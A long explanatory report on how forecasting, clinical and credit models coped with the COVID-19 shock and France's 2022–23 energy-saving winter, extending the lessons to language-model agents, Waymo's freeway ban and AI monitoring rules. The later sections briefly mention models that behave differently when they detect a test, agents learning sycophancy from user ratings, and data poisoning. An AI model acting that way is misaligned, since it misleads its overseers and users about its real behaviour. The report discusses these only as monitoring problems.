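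Adaptive models move towards recent load within weeks, so their starting point matters less for the general level of load. They help less with rare conditions. If the only recent hot days fell during lockdown, for example, the model's response to heat will be based on those days until the next summer.

Whether to train on pandemic data also depends on what the model is for. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* contains two models with different purposes. To measure how much electricity France saved in 2022, Doumèche and colleagues trained a model on data from 2014 to 2017, so that the pandemic could not affect the estimate of normal demand. To forecast load, they used data from 2013 to 2022, which included the lockdowns. *Automated Spatio-Temporal Weather Modeling for Load Forecasting* (2024) also kept the pandemic and the energy crisis in its training data for France,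 which ran from 2018 to 2022, and used a Kalman filter to adapt the models.

### France's energy-saving winter

The fall in French electricity demand in the winter of 2022–23 was another test of the methods that had worked in the lockdown. Gas prices had soared after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, many nuclear plants were out of service, and the government had asked the country to cut energy use by 10% over two years. From October 10 to March 1, demand was 10.6% below the level that Doumèche and colleagues expected from the weather and calendar. They based that level on behaviour in 2014–2017, so the gap may include changes from before the crisis. RTE estimated a 9% fall for the winter.

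The researchers searched the record from 2018 to 2023 for lasting changes and found that the two most important were the first lockdown and the start of this period. The later change was more gradual, with a transition from September 5 to October 10, and lasted far longer. The table gives the errors of day-ahead forecasts made without mobility data from September 2022 to February 2023.

| Method | MAPE | RMSE (MW) |
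|---|---|---|
| Copy of the previous day | 5.5% | 4,000 |
| Unadapted additive model | 3.5% | 2,300 |
| Random forest | 3.5% | 2,500 |
| Static filter | 3.1% | 2,100 |
| Dynamic filter | 1.9% | 1,400 |
| VIKING, the self-adjusting filter | 1.8% | 1,500 |
| Combination of models | 1.8% | 1,400 |

The ranking closely matches the one from 2020. The static filter again helped little, while the dynamic filter cut the additive model's error by almost half, to 1.9%. That is the same error as in the second part of the lockdown test, from mid-April to early June 2020. This is good evidence that the method can work outside lockdowns, because the cause, season and speed of the change were all different.

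The unadapted model forecast poorly even though its training data included lockdowns, apparently because a fall in demand caused by closed offices was little guide to one caused by high prices and public appeals. Combining models also improved accuracy less than in 2020, when the deliberately low Saturday forecasts had offset others that were too high. In 2022–23, the combination was no more accurate than VIKING alone by percentage error.

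Demand changed over five weeks, more slowly than in March 2020, which gave the filters time to adapt. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the models would perform in the first days of an abrupt shock. They also come from researchers at EDF and Orange who ran the models on past data, not from the forecasts RTE used that winter.

### Data centres

In 2025 and 2026, US operators were trying to forecast the growth of data centres. A data centre is a single new customer that can use as much power as a city, and its owner decides when it starts, whereas a lockdown changes the behaviour of millions of existing customers.

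A new 500 MW data centre would add 0.5% to the load on a 100,000 MW grid, too little to distinguish from ordinary forecast error. In a local area with 5,000 MW of load, it would add 10%, about as much as the lockdowns removed in many places. An adaptive model would learn the new level after some days of errors. Forecasters who know the opening date could avoid those errors by entering it in the model, much as they would a holiday.

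Owners can also take a running data centre off the grid. During the August 2020 heat wave, data centres in Silicon Valley Power's area moved about 100 MW of load to their own backup generators on request, according to CAISO. The weather and the calendar would not have predicted that drop, but the operator knew about it because it had helped arrange it.

Adapting to recent load does little for forecasts several years ahead, because recent load doesn't include data centres that haven't been built. Suppose developers propose 20 sites of 500 MW each, and each has a 40% chance of opening. The expected load is 4,000 MW out of a possible 10,000. If the projects depend on the same supply of chips and money, most may open or most may fail, so the load could be far above or below 4,000 MW. Planners can narrow that range by checking which projects have land and financing and have ordered equipment.

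## How did prediction models in hospitals and banks cope with the same shock?

Grid operators knew each hour's actual load almost as soon as the hour ended. Hospitals and banks also relied on prediction models in spring 2020, but they had to wait longer to learn whether a prediction was right. Doctors may need days to establish that a patient has a serious infection, and a bank may need a year to find out that a borrower won't repay. This wait, called the label delay, made errors much harder to confirm.

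### Michigan's sepsis alerts

Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems, to score each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The model alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off.

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the decision to "spurious alerting". They explain that the pandemic had changed which patients were in the hospital, and therefore how fever related to bacterial sepsis. In an invented example, 30 of the 100 patients with a fever in an ordinary month have bacterial sepsis. The pandemic then adds 200 feverish patients with COVID-19, five of whom also have bacterial sepsis.

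Ordinary month: 30 / 100 = 30% of feverish patients have sepsis
Pandemic month: 35 / 300 ≈ 12%

A model that has learned to treat fever as a strong sign of sepsis will raise too many alerts when many patients have fevers from COVID-19. For a model without any information about COVID-19, this is a concept shift, because the relationship between fever and sepsis has changed. A COVID-19 test result could have helped only once there were enough cases to learn from, as with the lockdown variable in a load model.

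In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They aligned the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
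| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but 43% more alerts. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. Having fewer patients can raise the share of patients with an alert, but not the number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered one, the share would have risen only to 14%, which is the earlier 953 alerts a day divided by the 6,634 remaining patients. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from a change in the patients who were there.

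Falling patient numbers also hid the problem at first. In the second week after the first case, there were slightly fewer alerts than before the pandemic, although the share of patients with an alert had begun to rise. A hospital that tracked only the number of alerts would have seen nothing unusual. Similarly, total electricity load could stay flat while homes used more power and businesses used less.

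Karandeep Singh, a co-author of both papers, said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses at Michigan had reported a rise in alerts to levels that "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

There is good evidence that nurses faced too many alerts, but much weaker evidence that the model had become less accurate, because Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They point out that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have identified people who were in danger. Those alerts could still have been unhelpful, since hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections. The word "spurious" in the earlier letter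 is therefore the hospital's judgement. The chair of the committee that made the decision co-wrote that letter, and the later paper says only that a shift in the data "could have" caused the increase.

The model had also performed poorly before the pandemic. A study of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan in 2018 and 2019, summarised by NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, found that it missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases. It sent alerts for about 6,900 stays (18%), of which at most 843 involved sepsis, so roughly seven alerts in eight were false. The study defined sepsis differently from the model's developer, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Still, the hospital lost much less by switching off this model than a grid operator would by abandoning a forecast that is usually within 3% of actual load.

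### Detecting a shift before the outcomes arrive

A hospital can look for a shift without waiting for outcomes by checking whether its model's inputs or outputs have changed. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, using 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, took between 2016 and 2020. Their classifier was built to detect 14 kinds of abnormality. One alarm used the images, each compressed by a neural network to 512 numbers. Another used the classifier's 14 outputs, and a third combined the two.

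Each alarm compared a recent sample of X-rays with an older one, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. In simplified form, it is:

gap = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If the patients haven't changed, X-rays from different samples resemble each other as closely as X-rays from the same sample, and the gap is about zero (0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.60 = 0). If the new X-rays look different, the similarity between the samples might fall to 0.55, making the gap 0.10. To judge whether that could be chance, the computer shuffles the X-rays between the two samples many times and recalculates the gap each time. The alarm sounds if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a gap at least as large.

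The combined alarm detected the start and end of the first COVID-19 wave, with a delay. The classifier's accuracy barely changed. Kore and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a patient with a condition higher than a patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC can stay the same when every score shifts in one direction, which is the kind of error that caused trouble on the grid. Suppose four patients without sepsis score 1, 2, 4 and 5, and one patient with sepsis scores 7. If the alert threshold is 6, there is one alert, and it is correct. If every score then rises by 3, there are three alerts, two of them false. But the patient with sepsis still ranks first, so AUROC is still 1. Even without such a shift, a model with a high AUROC can produce many false alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation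 of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a model with an AUROC of 0.86 produced six false alerts for every true one.

Inflated scores are only one possible reason for the stable accuracy in Mississauga. When Kore and colleagues created artificial shifts by adding patients of a particular age, sex or hospital, other accuracy measures barely moved either, including one that does penalise inflated scores. Accuracy was also averaged over 14 conditions, which can hide a decline in one of them. A computer program had extracted the diagnoses used to judge accuracy from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have changed how those reports were written. The classifier may also have gone on working. The study can't separate these explanations, so although it shows that accuracy is a poor way to detect a change in the data, it doesn't show that the change did any harm.

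The delay came largely from the number of X-rays the alarm needed. For the pandemic test, the researchers compared samples of 500 X-rays, each normally drawn from 30 days of data. The lockdown kept other patients away, so collecting enough X-rays took longer, which slowed detection.

Larger samples make an alarm more sensitive but slower. In one of the artificial shifts, the researchers added men to the new sample. With 4,000 X-rays per sample, the alarm went off once the added men made up 40% of the sample. With 500, it never went off. The hospital group averaged about 130 usable X-rays a day, so collecting 4,000 takes about a month. Sensitivity also varied between groups of patients, and the researchers couldn't explain why. With 4,000 X-rays, an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to set off the alarm, but it took an extra 30% of patients over 65.

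Later work shows why hospitals shouldn't treat every alarm as evidence of harm. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) studied two public X-ray classifiers that turn each image into 1,024 internal numbers and calculate their outputs from those. The researchers changed the internal numbers only in ways that the final calculation ignores, so every output stayed the same. In all six tests, an alarm based on the internal numbers went off, while one based on the outputs did not.

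They also altered the images in 30 ways, including blurring, darkening and rotating them. The internal alarm went off in 97% of these tests and the output alarm in 52%. Output-based signals better predicted the fall in accuracy on the study's main measure, although an internal signal did best on two others. The evidence is limited because the changes were artificial and neither classifier met the researchers' minimum standard of accuracy. But Kore and colleagues had found that their output alarm was nearly as sensitive as the combined one, so a hospital that monitors only the outputs may lose little sensitivity and avoid some false alarms.

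### Retraining when an alarm sounds

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used an output alarm to decide when to retrain a model. Every 24 hours, the model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. The researchers used records of 143,049 patients from general medical wards at seven Toronto-area hospitals, training the model on data from 2010 to 2018 and testing it on data from 2019 to August 2020.

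The alarm detected no shift between the period before the pandemic and the pandemic as a whole. When it was run on a 14-day window that moved through the data one day at a time, it detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. The longer comparison may have diluted a brief change, as PJM's average for March 2020 did by including two ordinary weeks.

Less newsworthy changes also made predictions worse. After one hospital changed how often it ordered blood tests for heart failure (BNP) and blood clots (D-dimer), the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. An upgrade to a third test, for heart damage, caused no detectable shift. PJM's staff could prepare for the lockdown by following the news, but changes in a hospital's test orders don't make the news, so automatic alarms are probably more useful for catching them.

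In the retraining test, the alarm checked 1,000 hospital stays at a time and went off when the probability of a chance result was below 1%. Each alarm triggered retraining on recent patients, and 60 days of data worked best. This approach predicted deaths better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic.

The paper reports a gain of 0.44 AUROC over the unchanged model, which is hard to believe. A gain that large would mean that a model little better than guessing became almost perfect, but the same paper gives AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the model in five broad diagnostic groups. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a model that started at 0.75 could gain at most 0.25. The 0.44 may be a misprint or use a different scale, so the study is better evidence that retraining helped than of how much it helped.

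The test also ran on past data. The researchers chose the alarm's threshold, the amount of data and the length of training by comparing results, apparently from the same 18 months in which they measured the gain. A hospital in March 2020 could not have chosen its settings this way. Training for too long made the model worse, because it overfitted to recent patients and lost what it had learned from earlier ones.

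Label delay limits this repair more than it limits updates to a load model. Suppose the alarm sounds on April 15. The model predicts deaths over two weeks, so full outcomes exist only for predictions made by April 1, and slow record-keeping can make that cutoff earlier. Most of the 60 days of training data would come from before the first wave. The French load filters, by contrast, could learn from each lockdown day as soon as it ended.

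### What banks reported

In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks that together held about 88% of UK bank assets. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, report that nine of them (around 35%) said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models. Bholat and colleagues think the likely cause was rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers postpone payments. Banks had to recalibrate traditional models as well.

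The survey answers are the banks' own impressions, given on a scale from a large negative to a large positive effect. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) cautions that they don't show the size of the effects more precisely than that, or whether the models mattered much to the banks' business. The survey also asked about model performance in general, so a bank could have been describing a credit model, a fraud model or something else.

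The other 17 banks may not have escaped the problem, because forbearance postpones the outcome that a credit model predicts. Suppose a bank counts a loan as in default after three missed monthly payments. A borrower loses her job in April, gets a three-month payment holiday, and then misses the payments due in July, August and September. The default enters the bank's data in September, so a model that had rated her as safe would still have looked accurate at the time of the survey in August.

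Forbearance can also prevent a default altogether, if the borrower finds work before the payment holiday ends. A model that had correctly rated her as a risk would then appear too pessimistic. Similarly, when the public responds to an appeal to save power, recorded load can fall below a sound forecast, but the grid operator can estimate the savings within days.

The government removed the need for credit predictions on one large group of loans. It guaranteed 100% of each Bounce Back Loan and let small firms borrow without any assessment of whether they were likely to repay. Banks had received more than 1.6 million applications by October 2020. The government wanted to get money to businesses quickly, not to work around failing models, but the scheme meant that a wrong prediction could no longer block a loan, and that taxpayers rather than banks would bear the loss if a firm didn't repay.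 By the end of the year, banks were using machine learning to identify the riskier loans among those they had already made.

### How the sectors compare

| | Grid operators | Michigan's sepsis alerts | UK banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How staff noticed | News of closures, then load below the forecast | Nurses reported too many alerts | The survey didn't ask |
| Time to confirm an error | Hours to days | Nobody published a measurement | Often months for loans |
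| Fallback | Manual overrides, reserves and re-dispatch | Ordinary care without the alerts | State guarantees for some loans |
| Who could intervene | Forecasters and operators on shift | The hospital's AI committee | The survey didn't ask |

Michigan was probably better prepared than most hospitals, because it already had a committee with the authority to stop a model. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 specialists for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* and found that nearly all the model failures the specialists described had been discovered by chance or through improvised checks. One specialist recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The interviewers found participants through personal contacts and referrals, so the study can't establish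 how common such failures are, but it does show that even people who work on these systems often lacked a routine way to detect them.

Checking predictions against outcomes can take far longer than it did for sepsis or loans. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* evaluates a risk score used across US veterans' hospitals by comparing each year's scores with what happened to patients the following year. The 2020 scores could not be fully checked this way until the end of 2021, whereas PJM could first check how its forecasts were handling the shock on the evening of March 16, 2020.

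The fallbacks differed because the models had different roles. The sepsis model only sent alerts to staff, who were looking after the patients anyway, so the hospital could switch it off. A grid operator can't plan the next day without a forecast, so PJM's staff corrected theirs instead of discarding it. Switching off an advisory model can still do harm if it sometimes catches what people miss. Neither Finlayson and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues report whether Michigan's staff took longer to recognise sepsis without the alerts.

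The hospital could have measured that loss by running the model silently, with its scores hidden from staff, and comparing the scores with later diagnoses. Finlayson and colleagues recommend silent running for models that are new to a hospital. Silent running would also create the side-by-side record that was missing for the grid's manual overrides.

Grid staff could also make finer adjustments, because they soon saw whether a cut had been too large. A hospital could raise the alert threshold instead of stopping all alerts, but it would need confirmed diagnoses to know which threshold still caught the patients with sepsis. Without them, a committee has little basis for choosing a setting between leaving the alerts unchanged and turning them off.

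Retraining the sepsis model would be harder still, because Epic Systems built it rather than the hospital. Subasri and colleagues also note that regulators haven't clearly defined which parts of a clinical AI system may change after it is authorised. Bholat and colleagues similarly warn that when a bank buys a model, the supplier holds the detailed knowledge of how it works, which makes it harder for the bank to monitor. Smaller banks reported that the pandemic had increased their use of outside suppliers.

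Hospitals may also have a reason not to look for errors. Owens and colleagues argue that the lack of monitoring can be strategic, because the law doesn't always hold institutions liable for harm they say they never knew about. Grid operators can't claim ignorance as easily, because outsiders can check their published forecasts.

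## Which of these lessons apply to AI systems in use now?

Grid forecasters had five advantages in spring 2020: they could soon check their forecasts against actual demand, their models produced a single number for each hour, everyone knew why demand had fallen, plenty of power plants stood idle, and trained staff were on duty day and night. Few other AI systems have all five. The table compares a load forecaster with a credit model, which scores how likely a borrower is to repay, and a language-model agent, which writes text and operates other programs to do tasks such as answering customers or editing software.

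| | Load forecaster | Credit model | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Within minutes or hours | After months, and never for rejected applicants | Quick for some tasks, such as code with good tests; often unknown |
| Output | One number per hour | One score per applicant | Text and sequences of actions |
| Cause of a sudden change | In the news | Sometimes in the news | Often hidden, such as a supplier's update |
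| Margin for error | Reserves and later forecasts | Capital held against losses | Whatever limits the owner sets |
| Staff | On shift at all hours | Loan officers for some decisions | Often nobody watching each action |

### Replacing the grid's advantages

A single numerical output makes errors easy to correct. If a load forecast is 4,000 MW too high every morning, a forecaster can subtract 4,000 MW. No similar correction works for an agent that issues a wrong refund one day and deletes the wrong file the next. Its owner has to track narrower measures, such as how often staff reverse its actions, and will miss any failures those measures don't cover. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, collected complaints about this from more than 250 workshop participants. One said it was often unclear "what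 exactly to monitor and how."

An agent may also give different results when it does the same task twice. Suppose it normally completes 90% of 100 test tasks. Its score will typically vary by about 3 points by chance, so a score of 86% is weak evidence that anything has changed. With 10,000 tasks, the typical variation is only 0.3 points, and a score of 86% would clearly show a change.

PJM's staff learned the cause of their problem from the news, but a company may not hear that its supplier has changed a model or that a new group of customers has started using it. The closest substitute for such news is a dated list of known changes to the model, its instructions and its users, which staff can compare with the date errors began. Comparing groups also helps, as it did when NYISO compared New York City with Long Island. If an agent's errors rise only among customers who write in Spanish, a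 general fault is unlikely to be the cause.

Idle power plants limited the harm from a bad forecast. Similarly, a bank that doubts its model can limit its losses by lending less to each new borrower. The owner of an AI agent that issues refunds can cap the amount of each one, and can delay hard-to-undo actions or require a person to approve them. With a cap of $50 per refund, 100 wrong refunds would cost at most $5,000.

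Round-the-clock staff are the hardest advantage to replace. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) for organisations that run physical infrastructure. The guidance urges caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Adding reviewers helps only up to a point, since people may be unable to keep up with a fast system. Where nobody is watching, automatic limits have to stop the system and then alert someone with the authority to leave it off.

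### What a slow outcome costs

Label delay is the wait between a prediction and its outcome. The longer it is, the more bad decisions a system makes before anyone can prove it has a problem. Suppose a bank makes 100 loans a day, and on June 1 its default rate doubles from the usual 2% to 4%. The bank needs the outcomes of about 500 loans to be confident of the change, because it would then see about 20 defaults instead of 10. But a default appears in its records only after three missed monthly payments, or about 90 days.

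Without a delay: 100 × 5 days = 500 loans, with 10 extra defaults
With a 90-day delay: 100 × (90 + 5) days = 9,500 loans, with 190 extra defaults

The bank needs the same evidence in both cases, but the delay makes the mistake 19 times as expensive. Grid operators were close to the first case. They could also start adapting their models after one day, while the bank would have nothing to learn from until September.

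By then, the correction could be wrong. Judging by Nikseresht's alarm, the lockdown affected PJM's load for 85 days. A shift of that length would end before the bank saw the first default from it. A model that adapted automatically would then adjust to conditions that no longer existed, and it would keep doing so for almost three months as the old outcomes arrived.

The bank might detect the change sooner by tracking first missed payments. If these were just as informative and appeared after 30 days, the bank would have made 3,500 loans, with 70 extra defaults, before noticing. Banks lost this signal in 2020 because of payment holidays. A bank can also check for changes in its applicants or their scores, as researchers did with hospital X-rays, but such a change doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate.

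For many agents, no one learns whether a task was done correctly unless someone checks. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes true outcomes after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable." The owner can pay people to judge a sample of the work. If an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and its error rate rises from 1% to 2%, a sample of 2,000 tasks would contain about 40 errors instead of 20, which is enough to detect the change.

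Reviewing 200 tasks a day: 10 days, with 1,000 extra errors
Reviewing 1,000 tasks a day: 2 days, with 200 extra errors

So the agent's owner, unlike the bank, can get outcomes faster by reviewing more answers. That requires five times as much reviewing every day, even when nothing is wrong. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error, but they may miss a false answer that sounds plausible.

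### Which practices carry over?

A bank can keep a frozen copy of a credit model as easily as an electricity forecaster can keep one of a load model. It then runs the old version on new applicants and compares the predictions with what happens later. A company that rents a language model from a supplier may be unable to freeze it, but can instead rerun a fixed set of tasks on it every week.

Forecasters held the load model constant to measure a change in people's behaviour. Giving an AI model a fixed set of tasks instead measures a change in the model. If an agent's scores on these tasks are steady but complaints rise, its users have probably begun to ask for different things. Fixed tasks are less reliable for models that can detect a test, because those models may behave differently in ordinary use.

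Either reference would be an improvement for many organisations. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether anyone had established performance baselines at all, and Owens and colleagues found in 2025 that hospital staff mostly discovered model failures by chance. These findings are good evidence that references are missing, but they don't measure how much harm the references would prevent.

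Running a candidate model in parallel works best when a model's output doesn't affect the outcome it predicts. Electricity load is nearly the same whichever model forecasts it, so an operator can compare both forecasts with the actual load. A bank can run a second model on the same loan applicants, but it learns only whether the people it lent to repaid. If the candidate would have approved someone the bank turned down, the bank won't find out which model was right.

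The problem is worse for an agent. A candidate can draft the first step of a task without carrying it out, and staff can compare its draft with the working agent's. But once the working agent has emailed a customer, the candidate would have to respond to the customer's reply to an email it didn't write. Longer comparisons need a simulated environment, and CISA recommends testing AI on separate equipment before using it in a working plant.

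Load forecasters also gained accuracy by combining varied models, mainly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Credit scores can be averaged in the same way, but most actions can't, such as deleting a file or keeping it. The owner of an agent can instead use other models to check its work. If two checkers each miss 10% of the agent's errors and their misses are independent, only 1% of the errors get past both. If the second checker misses half of the errors that the first one misses, 5% get past both. Models trained on similar data will probably miss some of the same errors, as PJM's eight models did when none had been trained on data from a lockdown. Rao and colleagues list the right balance between automated and human checking as an open question.

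Logging overrides should be easier now than it was for grid forecasters, because software can save a model's output before anyone changes it. CISA advises operators to record an AI system's inputs and outputs with their times, and to give the system its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell its decisions from people's. But an agent's work may be spread across several companies' computers, and workshop participants described logs from such systems as fragmented.

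The argument for giving each override an end date still rests mainly on experience with grid forecasts, where a manual reduction that suited mild spring days could leave the forecast far too low in a heat wave. An instruction to an AI agent can also outlast the conditions it was written for. If a travel company tells its agent during a storm to approve every refund for a cancelled flight, the instruction will keep costing the company money until someone remembers to remove it.

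CISA recommends setting thresholds at which an AI-controlled process returns to ordinary automation or manual control. It also warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to work without it. Having enough staff matters as much as their skills. If a bank's model decides 950 of 1,000 applications a day and its loan officers handle the other 50, switching off the model creates a backlog of 950 applications on the first day, so the bank's written fallback procedure doesn't work in practice. The bank could run the procedure for one branch or one morning to find out how much work its staff can absorb.

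### Waymo's retreat to city streets

An organisation can often stop using a model just in the situations where it has failed. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV called the repeated entries into work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety".

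Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, although the order covered only California. The company had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Technopolis News reports that rides on city streets continued while the company evaluated its performance.

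A driverless car can have a good safety record overall and still handle freeway construction badly. If one mile in 10,000 were near a construction site, and the crash risk there were ten times normal, the overall crash rate would rise by less than 0.1%. Monthly averages of grid forecast accuracy similarly hid the errors at 6 a.m.

The ban covers far more road than the construction zones where most of the trouble occurred. A narrower rule would have been harder to enforce because it would have depended on the cars recognising the closures, which they had probably failed to do, whereas a map is enough to keep a car off freeways. A limit on where a system may operate is most reliable when someone can check it without relying on the system's judgement.

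Technopolis News reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. A promise of repairs would be weak evidence, since Waymo had already faced a restriction and made changes after similar incidents on May 18, and its cars entered work zones again. But cars that stay off freeways produce no record of how they would behave there. Grid operators solved the equivalent problem by running the uncorrected model in the background. Waymo's tests with trained specialists could supply the missing evidence. The company said it would continue them, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

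Waymo could pull back because its passengers had another route, but PJM had to keep forecasting electricity demand every day, including Mondays. Companies that use credit models and agents are closer to Waymo's position. A bank can send all self-employed applicants to its loan officers, and a company can let an agent answer questions about payments but not make them.

### Should models adapt automatically?

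The best evidence for automatic adaptation is that it worked for forecasting French electricity demand in two very different crises, the lockdown and the energy-saving winter of 2022–23. There is also some support from outside electricity forecasting. Subasri and colleagues found in 2025 that retraining a hospital model after an alarm worked better than leaving it unchanged, and CISA advises operators to keep refining their models with new data.

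Under the same guidance, operators should watch for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false data for a model to learn from. An ordinary fault can have the same effect. Suppose load is steady at 60,000 MW, but a broken meter reports 48,000 MW for one day. A model that had correctly forecast 60,000 MW would adjust by a share of the apparent 12,000 MW error. That share is the gain, as in the French filters.

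Fast filter, gain 0.5: 60,000 − 0.5 × 12,000 = 54,000 MW
Slow filter, gain 0.095: 60,000 − 0.095 × 12,000 = 58,860 MW

The fast filter's next forecast is 10% too low, compared with about 2% for the slow filter. Bad data does the most harm to the setting that recovers fastest from a real shift.

Accurate data can mislead a model too if they describe something temporary, such as California's emergency energy saving in August 2020.

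Other systems' decisions shape the data they learn from, a problem that load models mostly avoid. If a credit model wrongly rejects a group of applicants, its data will never include the repayments that would have shown the mistake. An agent that learns from users' ratings could learn to agree with users whether or not they are right. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to monitor this tendency, known as sycophancy.

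Adaptation can also make a shift harder to notice. Nikseresht's alarm had less to detect because the load model was already correcting its errors. A workshop participant raised the same concern about monitoring for drift when a system responds quickly to monitoring results. Running a frozen copy alongside the adaptive model would keep the shift detectable, because the copy would not correct its errors.

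Frequent updates also complicate approval. A regulator or a hospital committee examines one version of a model, and if the model changes every night, the version in use a year later may behave quite differently. Article 43 of the EU AI Act normally requires a new assessment when a high-risk system changes significantly. If the system keeps learning, however, it doesn't need one for changes that its provider specified in advance and included in the original assessment.

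A provider could, for example, specify a limit on the size of each update. If the fast filter could move by no more than 2,000 MW a day, the broken meter would lower the forecast to 58,000 MW instead of 54,000. But if load really fell to 50,000 MW, the limited filter would still be 4,000 MW too high after three days, compared with 1,250 MW without the limit. An operator that had confirmed the cause could lift the limit by hand, much as the French researchers reset their filters on March 16.

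The objections to automatic adaptation are weakest for load forecasting, where outcomes arrive quickly, many meters would have to fail together to distort the total, and operators see every forecast. They are much stronger for credit models and agents. For these, an alarm that prompts staff to test and approve a retrained version is safer, though slower.

### Current rules and guidance

US guidance on monitoring AI is mostly voluntary. Rao and colleagues describe problems but set no requirements. They divide monitoring into six kinds. The first, checking that a system still works as intended, is closest to what load forecasters did. The other five cover infrastructure, people's use of the system, security, legal compliance and effects on society. One workshop participant said the plan for when a monitor detects an anomaly was unclear. PJM's staff could act on an error because someone on shift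 was already responsible for changing the forecast.

CISA's guidance is more practical. For a system that predicts when equipment needs maintenance, CISA suggests dashboards, a log of inputs and outputs, and statistical process control, the family of methods that includes the CUSUM alarm. It also asks operators to compare the numbers of false and true alarms. Michigan's sepsis alerts would have failed this test before the pandemic.

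NIST is planning further guidance for critical infrastructure. The concept note by Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, calls for systems that "degrade gracefully" in bad conditions and alert their human supervisors. One example is a plant-monitoring system that watches for conditions outside those in which engineers have verified it. A similar check on a load model's usual inputs would have found little wrong on the first day of a lockdown.

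The EU AI Act makes several of these practices compulsory for high-risk systems:

- Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it.
- Article 26 requires the organisations that use it to assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, and suspend it if they have reason to believe it presents a serious enough risk. They generally have to keep its logs for at least six months.
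- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life.

These articles don't set a maximum error or a deadline for detecting a shift. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. An organisation that learns the outcomes after a year would have to keep its logs at least that long to compare those outcomes with what the system predicted.

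These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, as National Law Review explains. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place.

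Even then, the duties will not apply equally to the three systems. The Act treats models that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk. In electricity supply, it covers AI used as a safety component, so it may not cover a forecast that only helps to schedule power plants. A language-model agent is high-risk if its purpose, such as screening job applicants, is on the Act's list, so the same model could fall under these rules in one company but not in another.
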